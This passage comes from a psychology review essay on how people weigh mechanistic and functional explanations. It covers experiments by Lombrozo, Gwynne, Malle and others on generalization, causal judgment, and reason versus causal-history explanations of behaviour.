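| Living thing, mechanism only | 35 | 5.62 | 4.97 |
| Living thing, function only | 65 | 4.80 | 5.99 |
| Artifact, mechanism only | 24 | 6.26 | 5.35 |
| Artifact, function only | 96 | 6.34 | 6.39 |

People who cited a function gave higher generalization ratings to items with the same function, whether they were judging plants or paintbrushes. Lombrozo and Gwynne estimated the difference at 0.90 points, counting everyone who mentioned a function and controlling for the kind of thing being judged. The corresponding difference for mechanisms was only 0.33 points, which could be due to chance, so mechanistic explanations did not reliably predict generalization by mechanism.

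For living things, though, people in the table who gave only a mechanism rated the item with the same mechanism higher than people who gave only a function (5.62 against 4.80). The difference is smaller in Lombrozo and Gwynne's analysis partly because they grouped people who gave both explanations with those who gave only a mechanism. People who gave both rated the item at about 4.9, much like those who gave only a function, so thinking of a function at all may have made people rely less on the gene. For artifacts, the explanation made almost no difference to how people used shared mechanisms.

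Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld interpret the result for living things as a sign that functional explanations are partly "mechanism-independent". A person who explains a plant's speckles by their effect on butterflies is thinking of an effect that different genes could produce, so she has less reason to care which gene a new plant has.

None of these differences is large. The kind of thing a person judged and whether she cited a function together account for about 8 percent of the variation in ratings for shared functions. We also can't tell from the experiment whether the explanation influenced the rating. Someone who already thought that function matters most in plants might both cite the butterflies and expect laks to resemble narps.

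### Supplying the explanation

In Lombrozo and Gwynne's second experiment, 484 people read sample explanations that were either all mechanistic or all functional. After reading each one, they rated new items as before. They then explained two further things themselves and again rated new items, which tested whether the kind of explanation they had read carried over.

| Average rating | After mechanistic explanations | After functional explanations |
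|---|---|---|
| Explanation supplied, shared mechanism | 5.67 | 5.57 |
| Explanation supplied, shared function | 5.69 | 6.07 |
| Own explanation, shared mechanism | 5.71 | 5.46 |
| Own explanation, shared function | 5.85 | 5.97 |

When Lombrozo and Gwynne supplied the explanation, the asymmetry appeared again. Ratings for shared functions averaged 0.38 points higher among people who had read functional explanations than among those who had read mechanistic ones, while ratings for shared mechanisms barely differed. Because people were randomly assigned to read one kind of explanation, we can attribute the difference to the explanation. But it accounts for only about 2 percent of the variation in ratings for shared functions. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who had read functional explanations would give the higher rating for shared functions about 58 percent of the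 time.

The carry-over to new things was weaker still. People who had read mechanistic explanations cited functions less often in their own explanations and shifted their ratings towards shared mechanisms relative to shared functions, but this shift accounted for only about 1 percent of the variation. It was larger for shared mechanisms (0.25 points, borderline significant) than for shared functions (0.12 points, not significant). This is the reverse of the asymmetry, so we shouldn't be too confident that only functional explanations affect how people generalize.

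### Why functions might matter more

Lombrozo and Gwynne had not expected the asymmetry, and they offer two possible reasons. One is that people may have understood the functions better. Hiding from predators is a familiar idea, but participants would not have heard of the XP2 gene or of polycleristyrene, the invented compound that makes one of the artifacts translucent. It is hard to judge what else a gene will do when you know only its name.

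The other possible reason is that a functional explanation adds more to the facts people already have. The direct cause of a feature nearly always helps to explain it, so "because of the XP2 gene" adds little for a reader who already knows that the gene causes the speckles. But a useful effect of a feature often doesn't explain the feature. Noses hold up glasses, for example, but we don't have noses in order to hold up glasses. So "to attract butterflies" adds the claim that this effect is the reason for the speckles, which is missing from the text about the narp.

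These two reasons predict different results in experiments that nobody has reported. If unfamiliar mechanisms are the problem, replacing XP2 with something people understand, such as a pigment the plant takes up from red soil, should make mechanistic explanations matter more. If functional explanations matter because they add information, they should matter less when the text already states that narps evolved speckles because speckles attract butterflies.

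Lombrozo and Gwynne take the asymmetry as evidence against the possibility that participants matched their ratings to their explanations because they guessed the experimenters wanted this. Participants could have done so equally well for mechanisms and functions, so the two effects should have been about the same size, but they weren't.

Vasilyeva, Ruggeri and Lombrozo tested 108 children aged four to seven, using mechanisms that are easier to understand. In one example, a child learned that a dax has special tape on one side. The tape makes the dax sticky, so it can pick up marbles. A puppet then explained why the dax was sticky by citing the tape, the marbles or the fact that it was a dax. Next, the child saw a closed box labeled with one fact about the object inside, such as that it could pick up marbles, and guessed whether the object was sticky.

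The six- and seven-year-olds were more confident that it was sticky when the label matched the puppet's explanation. This was true for both mechanisms and functions, so the children did not show the adults' asymmetry. Children of this age also rated the mechanistic explanations higher than the functional ones, which fits the idea that a mechanism guides generalization when people understand it. The comparison is loose, though, because the two studies differed in many ways besides how familiar the mechanisms were.

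The four- and five-year-olds' guesses did not depend on the explanation. Children seem to learn only gradually to use explanations when they generalize. Vasilyeva and colleagues mention a child in another study who explained that a zebra and some savannah grass had the same disease because the zebra eats the grass. When asked what else might have the disease, the child suggested a werewolf, because zebras and werewolves both have tails.

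### Does one basis crowd out the other?

If the two bases for generalization compete, people's ratings for tomas and laks should correlate negatively. Lombrozo and Gwynne calculated this correlation three times.

| Ratings | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 0.046 |
| Experiment 2, explanation supplied | 0.210 |
| Experiment 2, own explanation | −0.042 |

Only the correlation of 0.210 differed significantly from zero, and it was positive. With this many participants, a true correlation much below −0.13 is hard to reconcile with any of the three results. Strong competition between the two sets of ratings is therefore unlikely.

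The two kinds of explanation could still compete weakly. Some people give high ratings to nearly everything, and others keep to the middle of the scale. These habits raise or lower both of a person's ratings together, which pushes the correlation upwards and could cancel out a modest trade-off. A researcher could check this by also asking people how likely a property is to extend to a plant that shares neither the gene nor the function with the narp. Each person's answer would show how high they tend to rate things in general.

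Pooling living things with artifacts is a smaller concern. People rated artifacts higher on both measures, which by itself produces a small positive correlation. Adjusting for this difference in the first experiment changes the correlation from 0.046 to about −0.01, which is still almost zero.

A correlation near zero is also compatible with the trade-off that the first experiment found for living things. People who gave only a mechanism relied more on shared mechanisms and less on shared functions than people who gave only a function. But ratings still varied a great deal among people who gave the same explanation, so a trade-off of that size would lower the correlation among people who judged living things by only about 0.05, too little for Lombrozo and Gwynne to have detected.

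Even the effect of the supplied explanations might be a form of competition. People rated shared functions 6.07 after reading that narps have speckles to attract butterflies, and 5.69 after reading that a gene causes the speckles. The functional explanation may have raised the ratings, or the mechanistic one may have lowered them. Distinguishing these possibilities would have required a third group that read the facts without an explanation. Vasilyeva and colleagues raise the same doubt about their own results, since a puppet that talks about tape may discourage a child from thinking about marbles.

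The correlations also don't test whether a mechanism makes people doubt a function, as Heussen found for artifacts. The text stated both facts about the narp, and people could expect two plants with the same gene to have similar speckles without doubting the butterflies' role. A person could extend properties on both grounds and still think that only one really explains the speckles.

### Learning a kind of explanation

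One experiment with children did include a group that heard no explanations, although it measured how children explain new things rather than which properties they expect those things to have. Lombrozo, Bonawitz and Scalise (2018), in *Young children’s learning and generalization of teleological and mechanistic explanations*, showed 60 children, mostly aged four and five, five natural objects from an invented planet called Bizorm. One group heard purposes, for example that caves on Bizorm are very dark so that animals can hide in them. Another heard mechanisms, for example that the caves have no holes for light to shine through. The third group heard only remarks like "Wow, look at this!"

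The children then explained five things from Earth that they had not yet seen in the experiment, such as why a canyon is deep or why thunder is loud. The table shows the average number of explanations of each kind, out of five. The remaining answers fit neither kind, and many of them just restated the question.

| What children had heard | Mechanistic explanations | Teleological explanations |
|---|---|---|
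| No explanations | 2.40 | 0.35 |
| Mechanisms | 3.40 | 0.45 |
| Purposes | 2.00 | 1.05 |

Children who had heard mechanisms gave significantly more mechanistic explanations than the group that had heard none. Children who had heard purposes gave more teleological explanations, but this increase was not significant. The two increases did not differ significantly from each other. Kelemen's lesson about clouds had done little to change children's choices, and Lombrozo and colleagues suspect this was because she gave one example, while they gave five.

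Hearing mechanistic explanations did not make children give fewer purposes. This is weak evidence against competition, because children who had heard no explanations hardly mentioned purposes. Mechanistic explanations had more room to fall, and they were less frequent among children who had heard purposes (2.00 versus 2.40), but with 20 children in each group the difference could easily be chance.

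The children who heard no explanations gave about seven mechanisms for every purpose when they explained deserts and volcanoes in their own words. Kelemen's young participants, who were older than these children, mostly chose purposes for rocks and ponds when she offered them a purpose and a mechanism. Young children may like a purpose when somebody suggests it without being inclined to think of one themselves.

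### Deciding what belongs to a category

Explanations are also related to how people classify things. In a 2009 study by Lombrozo, which Lombrozo and Gwynne summarise, people read about an invented flower called the holing. Holings have brom compounds in their stems, which make them bend over as they grow, and this lets field mice spread their pollen. People explained why holings bend over, then chose which of two mystery flowers, one with brom compounds and one with a bending stem, was more likely to be a holing.

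Earlier research had found that people usually treat the features at the start of a causal chain as the most important for deciding what something is. This would favour the flower with brom compounds. People who explained the bending by the compounds showed this pattern, but those who explained it by the pollination did the reverse. They seem to have cared more about whether a flower bends than about what makes it bend.

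Here people could pick only one flower, so someone who picked the bending flower may still have thought that brom compounds are a good sign of a holing. People also gave their own explanations, as in Lombrozo and Gwynne's first experiment, so an existing view about what makes a flower a holing could have influenced both the explanation and the choice.

### Deciding what caused what

If people who think about functions care less about how an effect is produced, they might also count different things as its causes. Lombrozo (2010) tested this in *Causal–explanatory pluralism* with stories like this one.

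Alice wants to hear music, so she throws a juggling ball at the "on" button of a stereo. While the ball is in the air, Bob starts to pull out the stereo's power cord. If he succeeds, the ball will have no effect. But Carol also wants music, and she steps on the cord just in time to stop him. The ball hits the button, and the music starts.

The music would not have started if either Alice hadn't thrown the ball or Carol hadn't stepped on the cord. But only Alice's action transmits a force to the stereo. Carol prevented Bob from preventing the music, which philosophers call double prevention. On a dependence theory of causation, a cause is anything without which the effect would not have happened, so Carol caused the music as much as Alice did. On a transference theory, a cause must be physically connected to its effect, so only Alice caused it.

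Lombrozo expected people's judgments to depend on whether the women acted on purpose. If Carol wants music, she will probably find a way to protect it. If the cord were out of reach, she could grab Bob's arm instead. But if she steps on the cord by accident, the music depends on where her foot happens to land.

In the first experiment, 64 people read either this story or a similar one about ordering pens, and rated how appropriate it was to say that each character had caused the outcome. They rated the characters in Alice's and Carol's positions about equally when both had acted on purpose, but rated the one in Alice's position higher when both had acted by accident.

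To test whether Carol's wish for music merely made her more noticeable, Lombrozo gave 239 people stories in which the characters either acted normally or bungled what they meant to do. In the bungled version, Carol decides to step on the cord, but the thought makes her so nervous that she loses her balance and lands on it by accident. She still wants music, but "because she wanted the music to start" is now a worse explanation of her step. On a scale from 1 to 6, people rated the character in Alice's position 0.35 points higher than the one in Carol's when both acted normally, and 0.86 points higher when both bungled.

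This supports Lombrozo's view that the explanation matters, not just the wish. However, the change came almost entirely from the pen story. In the stereo story, the difference was 0.60 points in the normal version and 0.64 in the bungled one.

A further experiment with 192 people replaced intentions with functions. In one story, an Australian shrimp eats three kinds of plankton. Alphaplankton contain a chemical that makes the shrimp's skin reflect ultraviolet light. Bacterioplankton contain a chemical that would neutralise it, but a chemical in cromplankton prevents this. The cromplankton thus play the same role as Carol. Half the participants also learned that reflecting ultraviolet light helps the shrimp control its temperature, and that the shrimp evolved to eat alphaplankton and cromplankton for this reason.

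Across the stories, learning about a function made people more willing to call the factor in Carol's position a cause, but it did not raise their ratings of the factor in Alice's position. The effect was smaller than that of intentions, and people still preferred the direct physical cause. These results are also weaker evidence than Lombrozo and Gwynne's that the explanation was responsible, because the people who could explain the outcome by its function had read facts that the others had not.

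People gave more credit to an indirect cause when they had a function in mind, but their view of the direct cause may have stayed the same. These judgments therefore don't look like competition between a purpose and a mechanism.

Lombrozo suggests that people judge causes by what she calls "exportable dependence". We identify causes partly to predict and control what happens elsewhere, so we prefer causes whose effects would still follow if circumstances were slightly different. Physical contact usually makes an effect more reliable, and so does an intention, because a person who meets an obstacle can try another way. A function adds less reliability, because evolution or a designer fixes a feature in advance and the feature can't adapt to unforeseen obstacles. This would explain why functions changed people's judgments less than intentions did.

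The same idea could explain why neither basis for generalization displaces the other. A gene that gives narps dense speckles may well do the same in tomas, and butterflies that prefer dense speckles on narps may well prefer them on laks. Someone who expects both relations to hold in new plants doesn't need to choose between them.

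## How do people choose between reasons and causal histories when they explain behaviour?

People also explain each other's actions by purposes, but the purpose of an action belongs to the person who performs it. If a woman votes for a candidate because she wants lower taxes, she knows that she wants them, whereas a narp knows nothing about butterflies. Someone else might explain her vote by the family she grew up in, which she may not have thought about. As with the narp's gene, the question is whether learning about this background makes people less willing to explain her vote by what she was trying to achieve.

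### Malle's theory

The psychologist Bertram Malle proposes that people first judge whether a behaviour was intentional. In *The Social and Moral Cognition of Group Agents* (2010), he describes experiments on this judgment that he and Joshua Knobe published in 1997. People rated how intentional each of 20 behaviours was, and any two people's ratings correlated at 0.64 on average. Giving some of them a definition of "intentional" did not increase their agreement, so they seem to have already shared a concept of it.

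This concept has five parts. People think someone has an intention if she wants an outcome, believes that an action will lead to it, and so decides to take that action. To count as acting intentionally, she must also be aware of what she is doing and have the skill to do it. A beginner who aims a dart at the bullseye and hits it by luck intended to hit it, but most people would hesitate to say she hit it intentionally.

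The meaning of an explanation depends on whether people judge the behaviour to be intentional. Malle, Knobe and Nelson, in *Actor–Observer Asymmetries in Explanations of Behavior*, compare saying that a student called Anne studied all night because she wanted to do well with saying that she was nervous about her results because she wanted to do well. Her desire to do well was her reason for studying, which she chose to do, but only a cause of her nervousness, which she did not choose.

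Malle calls explanations of unintentional behaviour "cause explanations", and he thinks they work like explanations of any physical event. People can explain intentional behaviour in three ways.

| Why did she vote for him? | Type of explanation | What it cites |
|---|---|---|
| "Because she wanted lower taxes" | Reason | A desire in light of which she chose him |
| "Because she grew up in a business family" | Causal history | Something that lay behind her reasons |
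| "Because the polls stayed open late" | Enabling factor | Something that let her carry out her choice |

If she had meant to vote for somebody else and marked the wrong box, "because the print was small" would be a cause explanation.

People seldom cite enabling factors. The late closing time explains how she managed to vote, but not why she preferred this candidate, so it hardly competes with the other two explanations.

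Someone who says that a voter chose a candidate because she wanted lower taxes is giving a reason explanation. They assume that she had lower taxes in mind when she chose and that, from her point of view, wanting them was a sensible ground for her choice. A causal-history explanation requires neither assumption. In one of Malle's examples, someone says that Kim didn't vote because she is lazy. They don't mean that Kim considered her laziness and concluded that she should stay at home.

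The wording alone doesn't always show which kind of explanation a speaker is giving. "Because she grew up in a business family" would be a reason explanation if the voter had thought, "My parents ran a shop, so I should support someone who helps shops." Malle developed a coding scheme, F.Ex, to classify explanations, and two trained coders apply it independently to people's own words.

The scheme separates some explanations that older theories grouped together, because those theories sorted explanations only by whether they cited the person or the situation. For example, "she yelled at him because he broke the window" and "she yelled at him because it was hot outside" both cite the situation. The first is a reason explanation, because she knew about the window and yelled in light of it. She need not have thought about the heat, so the second is a causal history.

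A childhood in a business family is more like an origin mechanism for the voter's desire than like a process in her brain. But she need not have had either cause in mind when she voted, so someone who learns of either might suspect that lower taxes weren't what really moved her.

### Actors and observers

In 1972, Edward Jones and Richard Nisbett claimed that people tend to explain their own actions by the situation and other people's actions by stable personality traits. Textbooks still presented this as well established when Malle reviewed 173 studies of it in 2006. He found an average difference of between −0.015 and 0.095 standard deviations, which is practically zero.

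Malle and his colleagues predicted a different contrast, in which actors (people explaining their own behaviour) give more reasons and fewer causal histories than observers do. They tested this in six studies. The table shows the average number of each kind of explanation that people gave for an intentional action. In the last three studies, the observers in the table did not know the actors.

| What people explained | Reasons: actors | Reasons: observers | Causal histories: actors | Causal histories: observers |
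|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour they had recently tried to explain | 1.31 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 1.14 |
| Common behaviours chosen by the researchers | 1.27 | 0.99 | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| Behaviour that came up in conversation | 1.23 | 0.85 | 0.21 | 0.40 |
| Surprising or puzzling actions | 0.96 | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.49 |
| Actions during a personal conflict | 1.82 | 1.46 | 0.36 | 0.62 |
| Actions in a story from the actor's life | 1.79 | 1.04 | 0.58 | 0.93 |

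In the first study, actors and observers could have chosen different sorts of behaviour to write about. The second controlled for this by having everyone explain behaviours from the same list, such as telling a lie or going out of their way to help a friend, and the difference between actors and observers remained. The third found the same difference in explanations that no researcher had asked for, which coders took from recorded conversations between pairs of students.

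Malle and colleagues then combined the six studies with three others, for a total of more than 1,300 participants and 8,000 explanations. The difference in how actors and observers balanced reasons against causal histories averaged 0.69 standard deviations, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.57 to 0.81. Jones and Nisbett had predicted that actors and observers would differ in whether they cited the person or the situation, but that difference averaged only 0.03. All participants came from North America, and Malle and colleagues caution that the pattern could differ in cultures where people see members of their own group much as they see themselves.

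Observers gave fewer reasons and more causal histories than actors in every study. They also gave fewer explanations altogether. In the study of puzzling actions, for example, they gave 0.50 fewer reasons per action than actors and only 0.26 more causal histories. The causal histories may therefore not have displaced the reasons. Observers may have had trouble thinking of reasons and cited whatever else they could.

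### Knowledge and self-presentation

In the study of puzzling actions, Malle and colleagues found that knowing the actor well did not significantly change the balance between reasons and causal histories in observers' explanations. Some observers explained what a stranger had done, and others explained what someone they knew well had done. If observers give fewer reasons because they don't know what the actor was thinking, they should have given more reasons for people they knew well. Seeing the action, rather than hearing about it, made no difference to the balance either.

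However, these observers had chosen which actions to explain, and those who wrote about strangers may have picked actions that were easy to explain. The next study removed this choice. Fifty students each described a conflict with a romantic partner, friend or parent, and explained particular things that they and the other person had done. Other students listened to the recordings and explained the same behaviour. The students who knew the other person gave 1.45 reasons per action, and the listeners gave 1.47.

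Malle and colleagues suggest that getting to know someone reveals as much about her personality and past as about her reasons, so the balance between reasons and causal histories stays the same. Knowing the person did affect which reasons people gave. Students who knew the other person cited beliefs more often than desires (0.98 against 0.60), whereas listeners cited desires more often than beliefs (0.78 against 0.60). A stranger can often guess what someone wants, but has more difficulty guessing what she believes about her circumstances.

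The last of the six studies tested whether people choose explanations to make a good impression. Students told a story from their own lives and then answered questions about why they had acted that way. Each was paired with an observer, who heard the recorded story and answered the same questions. In 14 of the 29 pairs, the researchers asked both students to present the storyteller as positively as possible.

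| Who explained the action | Reasons | Causal histories |
|---|---|---|
| Actors, no special instruction | 1.79 | 0.58 |
| Actors making a good impression | 1.96 | 0.87 |
| Observers, no special instruction | 1.04 | 0.93 |
| Observers making the actor look good | 1.81 | 0.83 |

Observers who tried to make the actor look good gave about as many reasons as actors normally do and almost as many causal histories as other observers. They seem to have added reasons without giving up causal histories. With so few pairs, the change in the balance between the two fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). Students trying to make a good impression also gave more explanations overall, an average of 2.2 compared with 1.5, so they had more chances to mention both kinds.

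Reasons may help make a good impression because they present someone as thinking and choosing, while causal histories draw attention to forces outside their awareness or control. The observers were strangers and had to infer the reasons. Those trying to make a good impression offered 13 reasons hedged with a phrase such as "I guess" or "maybe", compared with 4 from the other observers. Malle and colleagues conclude that observers can often work out plausible reasons but normally don't make the effort. If so, an observer who mentions only an actor's upbringing may not doubt that the actor had reasons.

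Self-presentation explains actors' use of reasons less well, since asking actors to make a good impression barely changed how many reasons they gave. Malle and colleagues think actors may also cite reasons because they remember them from when they decided to act, but the six studies did not test this directly.

### Individuals and groups

People also explain the actions of groups differently from those of individuals. Malle reports three experiments that he and Matthew O'Laughlin published in 2002, in which people imagined a friend asking them to explain an action. Some explained an individual's action, such as why Nina used drugs, and others explained the same action by a group, such as why the high school seniors used drugs.

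O'Laughlin and Malle distinguished two kinds of group. Members of an aggregate group, such as high school seniors, all do the same thing but decide separately. A jointly acting group, such as a committee, deliberates and decides as one. The table shows reasons as a percentage of all the reasons and causal histories people gave.

| Experiment | Individual | Aggregate group | Jointly acting group |
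|---|---|---|---|
| First | 71% | 56% | not tested |
| Second | 71% | 62% | 81% |
| Third | 66% | 46% | 86% |

O'Laughlin and Malle attribute the lower figures for aggregate groups to convenience. One senior may have used drugs out of curiosity, another to fit in and a third to forget an exam. Listing all these reasons would be tedious, but a single causal history, such as growing up in a town where drugs are easy to get, could have led to all of them. Someone who cites the town can still believe that every student had a reason.

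Percentages can also make the two kinds of explanation look more opposed than they are. If people gave as many reasons for aggregate groups as for individuals, but added more causal histories, the percentage of reasons would still fall. These figures therefore show which kind of explanation people emphasise, but not whether they gave fewer reasons.

Reasons made up an even higher percentage of explanations for jointly acting groups than for individuals. Malle suggests that this may be because a committee's deliberations are easy to imagine, or because people think an intention must be strong if the members settled on it despite their disagreements. He adds that people often use reasons to make such groups seem menacing. At Nuremberg, for example, the Allied prosecutors described the leading Nazis as conspirators with shared aims and plans. Reasons present an action as deliberate, which makes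 a crime look worse, as well as making a good action look better.

### Does a causal history displace a reason?

These studies measured only which explanations people gave. A direct test would tell some people that the voter grew up in a business family and tell others something irrelevant. Both groups would then rate how likely it is that she voted for lower taxes and how intentional her vote was. None of the actor–observer or group experiments did this. Jern, Derrow-Pinion and Piergiovanni note that psychologists have done much less research on how people explain behaviour than on causal explanation in general.

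Malle and colleagues reported in 2000 that a reason explanation stopped making sense when they denied that the agent was aware of the reason. If someone says that Anne invited Ben to dinner because he had helped her paint her room, then adds that Anne didn't know he had helped, his help can no longer be her reason. Similarly, people rejected a purpose for the gophers' pointy claws when the claws had arisen by accident, because the purpose had played no part in how they arose. Most causal histories don't deny awareness, so a woman's wish for lower taxes can still be her reason even if it is explained by her coming from a business family.

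A causal history can make a reason more likely. Suppose half of the people who voted for the candidate did so to get lower taxes. Of these people, 30 percent grew up in business families, compared with 10 percent of his other voters. Learning that the woman grew up in a business family should raise our estimate of the probability that she voted for him to get lower taxes from 50 to 75 percent. Her upbringing is evidence for this reason because growing up in a business family can make people want lower taxes.

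Other causal histories would weaken the belief that someone acted for a particular reason. If we learned that a woman had always voted as her father told her to, we would have less need to explain her vote by her desire for lower taxes. People might also take a causal history to mean that the behaviour wasn't intentional. "She yelled because it was so hot" could mean that the heat put her in a bad mood and she considered her options and chose to yell, or that it made her lose control. On the second reading, the heat simply caused the yelling, and she had no reason for yelling that could compete with the heat as an explanation.

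Research on discounting helps only a little in deciding how often this happens. John McClure reviewed the subject and drew attention to experiments in which people discounted too little or not at all. According to Khemlani and Oppenheimer, he concluded that discounting is not universal and depends partly on how causes interact and whether they are associated. A business upbringing and a wish for lower taxes are closely associated, so on McClure's view we shouldn't assume that one would displace the other. Khemlani and Oppenheimer also describe the opposing view, that discounting is pervasive in daily life and appears early in childhood.

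Many experiments in this debate asked people to weigh the person against the situation. The broken window and the heat are both part of the situation, so someone who gives the situation more weight might be citing either a reason or a causal history. Even clear discounting on such a scale would therefore not show that a causal history had displaced a reason.

Khemlani and Oppenheimer note that almost every model of discounting since Kelley's leaves out the difference between doubting that a cause was present and giving it less credit for the effect. The difference matters when one cause leads to another. A person might be certain that the voter wanted lower taxes and still give her upbringing most of the credit for her vote.

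### Are reasons causes?

In 1963, the philosopher Donald Davidson argued that reasons are themselves causes. Suppose the voter wants lower taxes and also owes the candidate's sister a favour. Either would be a reason to vote for him, but she may have voted for him only because of the favour. According to Davidson, the reason someone acts on differs from the other reasons they have because it causes the action.

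If he is right, a reason and its causal history can be part of the same causal chain. The voter's upbringing caused her to want lower taxes, and that desire caused her to vote for the candidate. Accepting that her upbringing caused the desire gives us no ground for denying that the desire caused the vote. Kim's exclusion argument doesn't apply here, because her upbringing and her desire are not simultaneous causes of the vote.

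Davidson's argument is about what reasons are, and it doesn't establish that ordinary people think of them as causes. According to Malle's theory, people do think reasons cause actions, but they also think reasons make actions rational. If someone wants to get in shape and believes running will help, it makes sense for her to run. An upbringing can cause an action without making it rational in this way.

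*The practical other* (Perner, Priewasser and Roessler, 2018) argues that everyday explanations of action depend mainly on whether the action makes sense. Suppose someone walks to the cafeteria. On their account, we understand this by seeing that it would be good for her to eat and that the cafeteria has food. These facts about the world count in favour of going there, and we needn't start from her beliefs or desires. Perner and colleagues call this way of understanding people "teleology" because it treats an action as directed at something worth achieving. If the cafeteria is closed, she was wrong to think she had a good reason to go.

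Perner and colleagues believe that young children reason only in this way. In a well-known test, a boy called Max leaves chocolate in one place, and someone moves it while he is away. Children under about four expect Max to look where the chocolate actually is, since that is where he has good reason to look. Older children expect him to look where he left it. Perner and colleagues suggest that the older children still look for facts that would favour an action, but can now do so from Max's mistaken point of view.

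The test fits this account, but it doesn't show that adults normally explain actions by facts rather than mental states. They might do either, depending on the action. People's words are also hard to interpret. In one of Malle's examples, someone turns on a sprinkler "because the plants were dry". Malle classifies this as a belief reason in which the speaker has left out "I thought". Perner and colleagues could read it literally, as citing a fact that favoured watering the plants.

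The choice between these wordings does suggest whether the speaker shares the belief. According to Malle and colleagues, an observer who says that a woman turned on the sprinkler because the plants were dry seems to agree that they were dry. An observer who adds "she thought" suggests that she may have been wrong. In their first study, actors gave an average of 1.20 belief reasons without such a phrase and 0.24 with one, while observers gave 0.33 without and 0.78 with one.

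A causal history might therefore lead people to stop explaining an action by the fact that supposedly favoured it, while they still explain it by the agent's belief in that fact. Khemlani and Oppenheimer describe researchers who blame a bad review of their paper on the reviewer's commitment to a rival theory. At first, the researchers might have said that he rejected the paper because it was weak. Once they think about his own theory, they may say instead that he rejected it because he thought it was weak. They still explain the rejection by the reviewer's reason, but they now explain that reason by his commitment to the rival theory.

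On the account Perner and colleagues defend, this is a substantial change, because the authors no longer see the reviewer as responding to a good reason. On Malle's account, the authors have given the same reason in different words and added a causal history. To detect the change, an experiment would have to record not only whether people still cited a reason, but also whether they presented it as a fact or as something the agent merely believed.

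## Why would a known mechanism make a purpose seem less apt?

A mechanism and a purpose can both be true. A voter's upbringing is compatible with her wish for lower taxes, as the XP2 gene is with the explanation about butterflies. But Heussen found that people discount the function of an artifact's feature once they accept a mechanism for it. This is sometimes reasonable, because some mechanisms are good evidence against a purpose, as frost was in the sharp stone example. A mechanism that isn't such evidence might still make a purpose seem less apt in at least five ways. Most of the evidence about these five comes from experiments on other questions, such as how strong a cause seems or how well people think they understand a machine.

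Suppose people rate "to attract butterflies" lower after reading about the gene. For each account, the table lists why the rating would drop and what should reverse the drop.

| Account | Why the rating falls | What should restore it |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken rivalry | The gene seems to explain the speckles without any help from butterflies | Explaining that the gene spread because of butterflies |
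| One answer | The question already has an answer, so another seems redundant | Asking only whether each explanation is true |
| Added step | The gene looks like an extra step between the butterflies and the speckles, where something could go wrong | Stressing that the gene was there all along |
| Enough explained | The speckles no longer seem puzzling | Making the gene a less satisfying explanation |
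| Attention | People are thinking about how things work | Reminding them of what things are for |

### Mistaken rivalry

People may treat the gene and the butterflies as separate causes of the same effect, like the rain and the sprinkler, and overlook that butterflies could only have spread speckles by spreading something in the plant that produces them. If so, learning about the gene should make people less confident that the speckles have any purpose, especially if they think the gene could easily have spread without butterflies. Accepting the butterfly explanation should likewise make them less sure of the gene.

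The way people reason about independent causes makes this account doubtful. They tend to explain away too little, possibly because they use prior knowledge to add links between the causes, a proposal Cruz and colleagues discuss. Mistaken rivalry requires the opposite error of overlooking a link that exists. People could still make that error about narps if they know little about how genes spread.

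Adults also seem to think that mechanisms and functions belong together. In *Strong but wrong*, McCarthy, Courtney and Keil (2024) asked 60 adults to rate statements about an artifact or a body part, such as a laser welder or a fish's swim bladder. The adults agreed more strongly that knowing how the thing works implies knowing what it is for than that knowing what it is for implies knowing how it works. People would not see the rain and the sprinkler this way, because knowing about one does not imply knowing about the other. However, the statements in the study concerned constitutive mechanisms, whereas the gene is an origin mechanism, and a geneticist could know that XP2 produces speckles without knowing anything about butterflies.

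Some evidence suggests that people can mistake a step in a causal chain for a rival cause. In *Mediators or Alternative Explanations*, Nagel and Stephan found that learning that a known cause has its effect through somebody's intentional action leads to intuitions of "causal intransitivity". For example, someone might agree that a drought led bakers to raise their prices, and that the bakers' decision made bread more expensive, but deny that the drought made bread more expensive.

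Most features of artifacts result from somebody's action, so this could help explain why Heussen found discounting only for artifacts. But Lombrozo and Carey's students readily accepted both explanations when Sally enlarged her caves for their echoes, and less readily when she did it only because large caves were popular. An intentional action may therefore compete with a purpose mainly when the person acting doesn't have that purpose in mind, and the makers of artifacts usually do.

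### One answer

People may also lower their rating of a purpose without doubting it, because they assume a why-question should get only one answer and they have already heard one. Ratings of relevance and probability can differ in this way, as they did for the watch that broke when a hammer hit it. If this account is right, the drop should disappear when people judge only whether each explanation is true, or when they answer separate questions about how the speckles arose and what they are for.

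The students in Lombrozo and Carey's study could mark several answers, and for planned features most of them marked both kinds of explanation. The one-answer account predicts this, but no comparison group had to choose only one answer, so we can't tell whether the result depended on letting students mark several.

The account might also explain why discounting appeared only for artifacts. Lombrozo and Gwynne's participants gave both kinds of explanation together less often for artifacts than for living things. If people expect a single answer more strongly for artifacts, a second answer should seem more redundant there. We would still need to know why they expect this.

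Because "why" is ambiguous, the first answer people get can determine which question they think they are discussing. Someone who has just read about a gene may take "Why do narps have speckles?" to be about development, and so find an answer about butterflies off topic. "How does this work?" is ambiguous too. Zemla and Corral (2024), in *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, give the example of someone trying to connect a phone to a wireless speaker, who wants instructions rather than an account of radio waves.

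A purpose could also seem redundant because the mechanism already implies it. After a full account of how a microwave oven heats food, "it is for heating food" adds very little. McCarthy and colleagues tested how much people can infer this way by teaching 80 adults either the function or the mechanism of an unfamiliar thing. Everyone then answered three multiple-choice questions about the function and three about the mechanism. Guessing would give an average of 0.75 correct answers out of three. The last row of the table comes from a separate experiment.

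| What people had learned | Function questions correct | Mechanism questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| Function only | 2.75 | 1.97 |
| Mechanism only | 2.13 | 2.34 |
| Nothing | 1.06 | 1.09 |

People who had learned only the mechanism could work out much of the function, so telling them the function would have been partly redundant. But people who had learned only the function could also work out much of the mechanism, although adults think this inference is weaker. The pictures with the lessons may have helped both groups.

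Young children don't seem to share adults' intuition that someone who knows how a thing works also knows what it is for. McCarthy, Courtney and Keil (2024), in *Children's unexpected inferences across knowledge types*, described twins, one of whom knew what a thing was for while the other knew how it worked. Both adults and children aged six to nine tended to say that the twin who knew how it worked knew more. When asked which twin knew both facts, adults chose the one who knew how it worked an average of 2.17 times out of three, but six- and seven-year-olds did so only 1.53 times, about chance. If a purpose seems redundant because people think the mechanism implies it, young children should be less inclined than adults to rate the purpose lower after hearing the mechanism.

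### Added step

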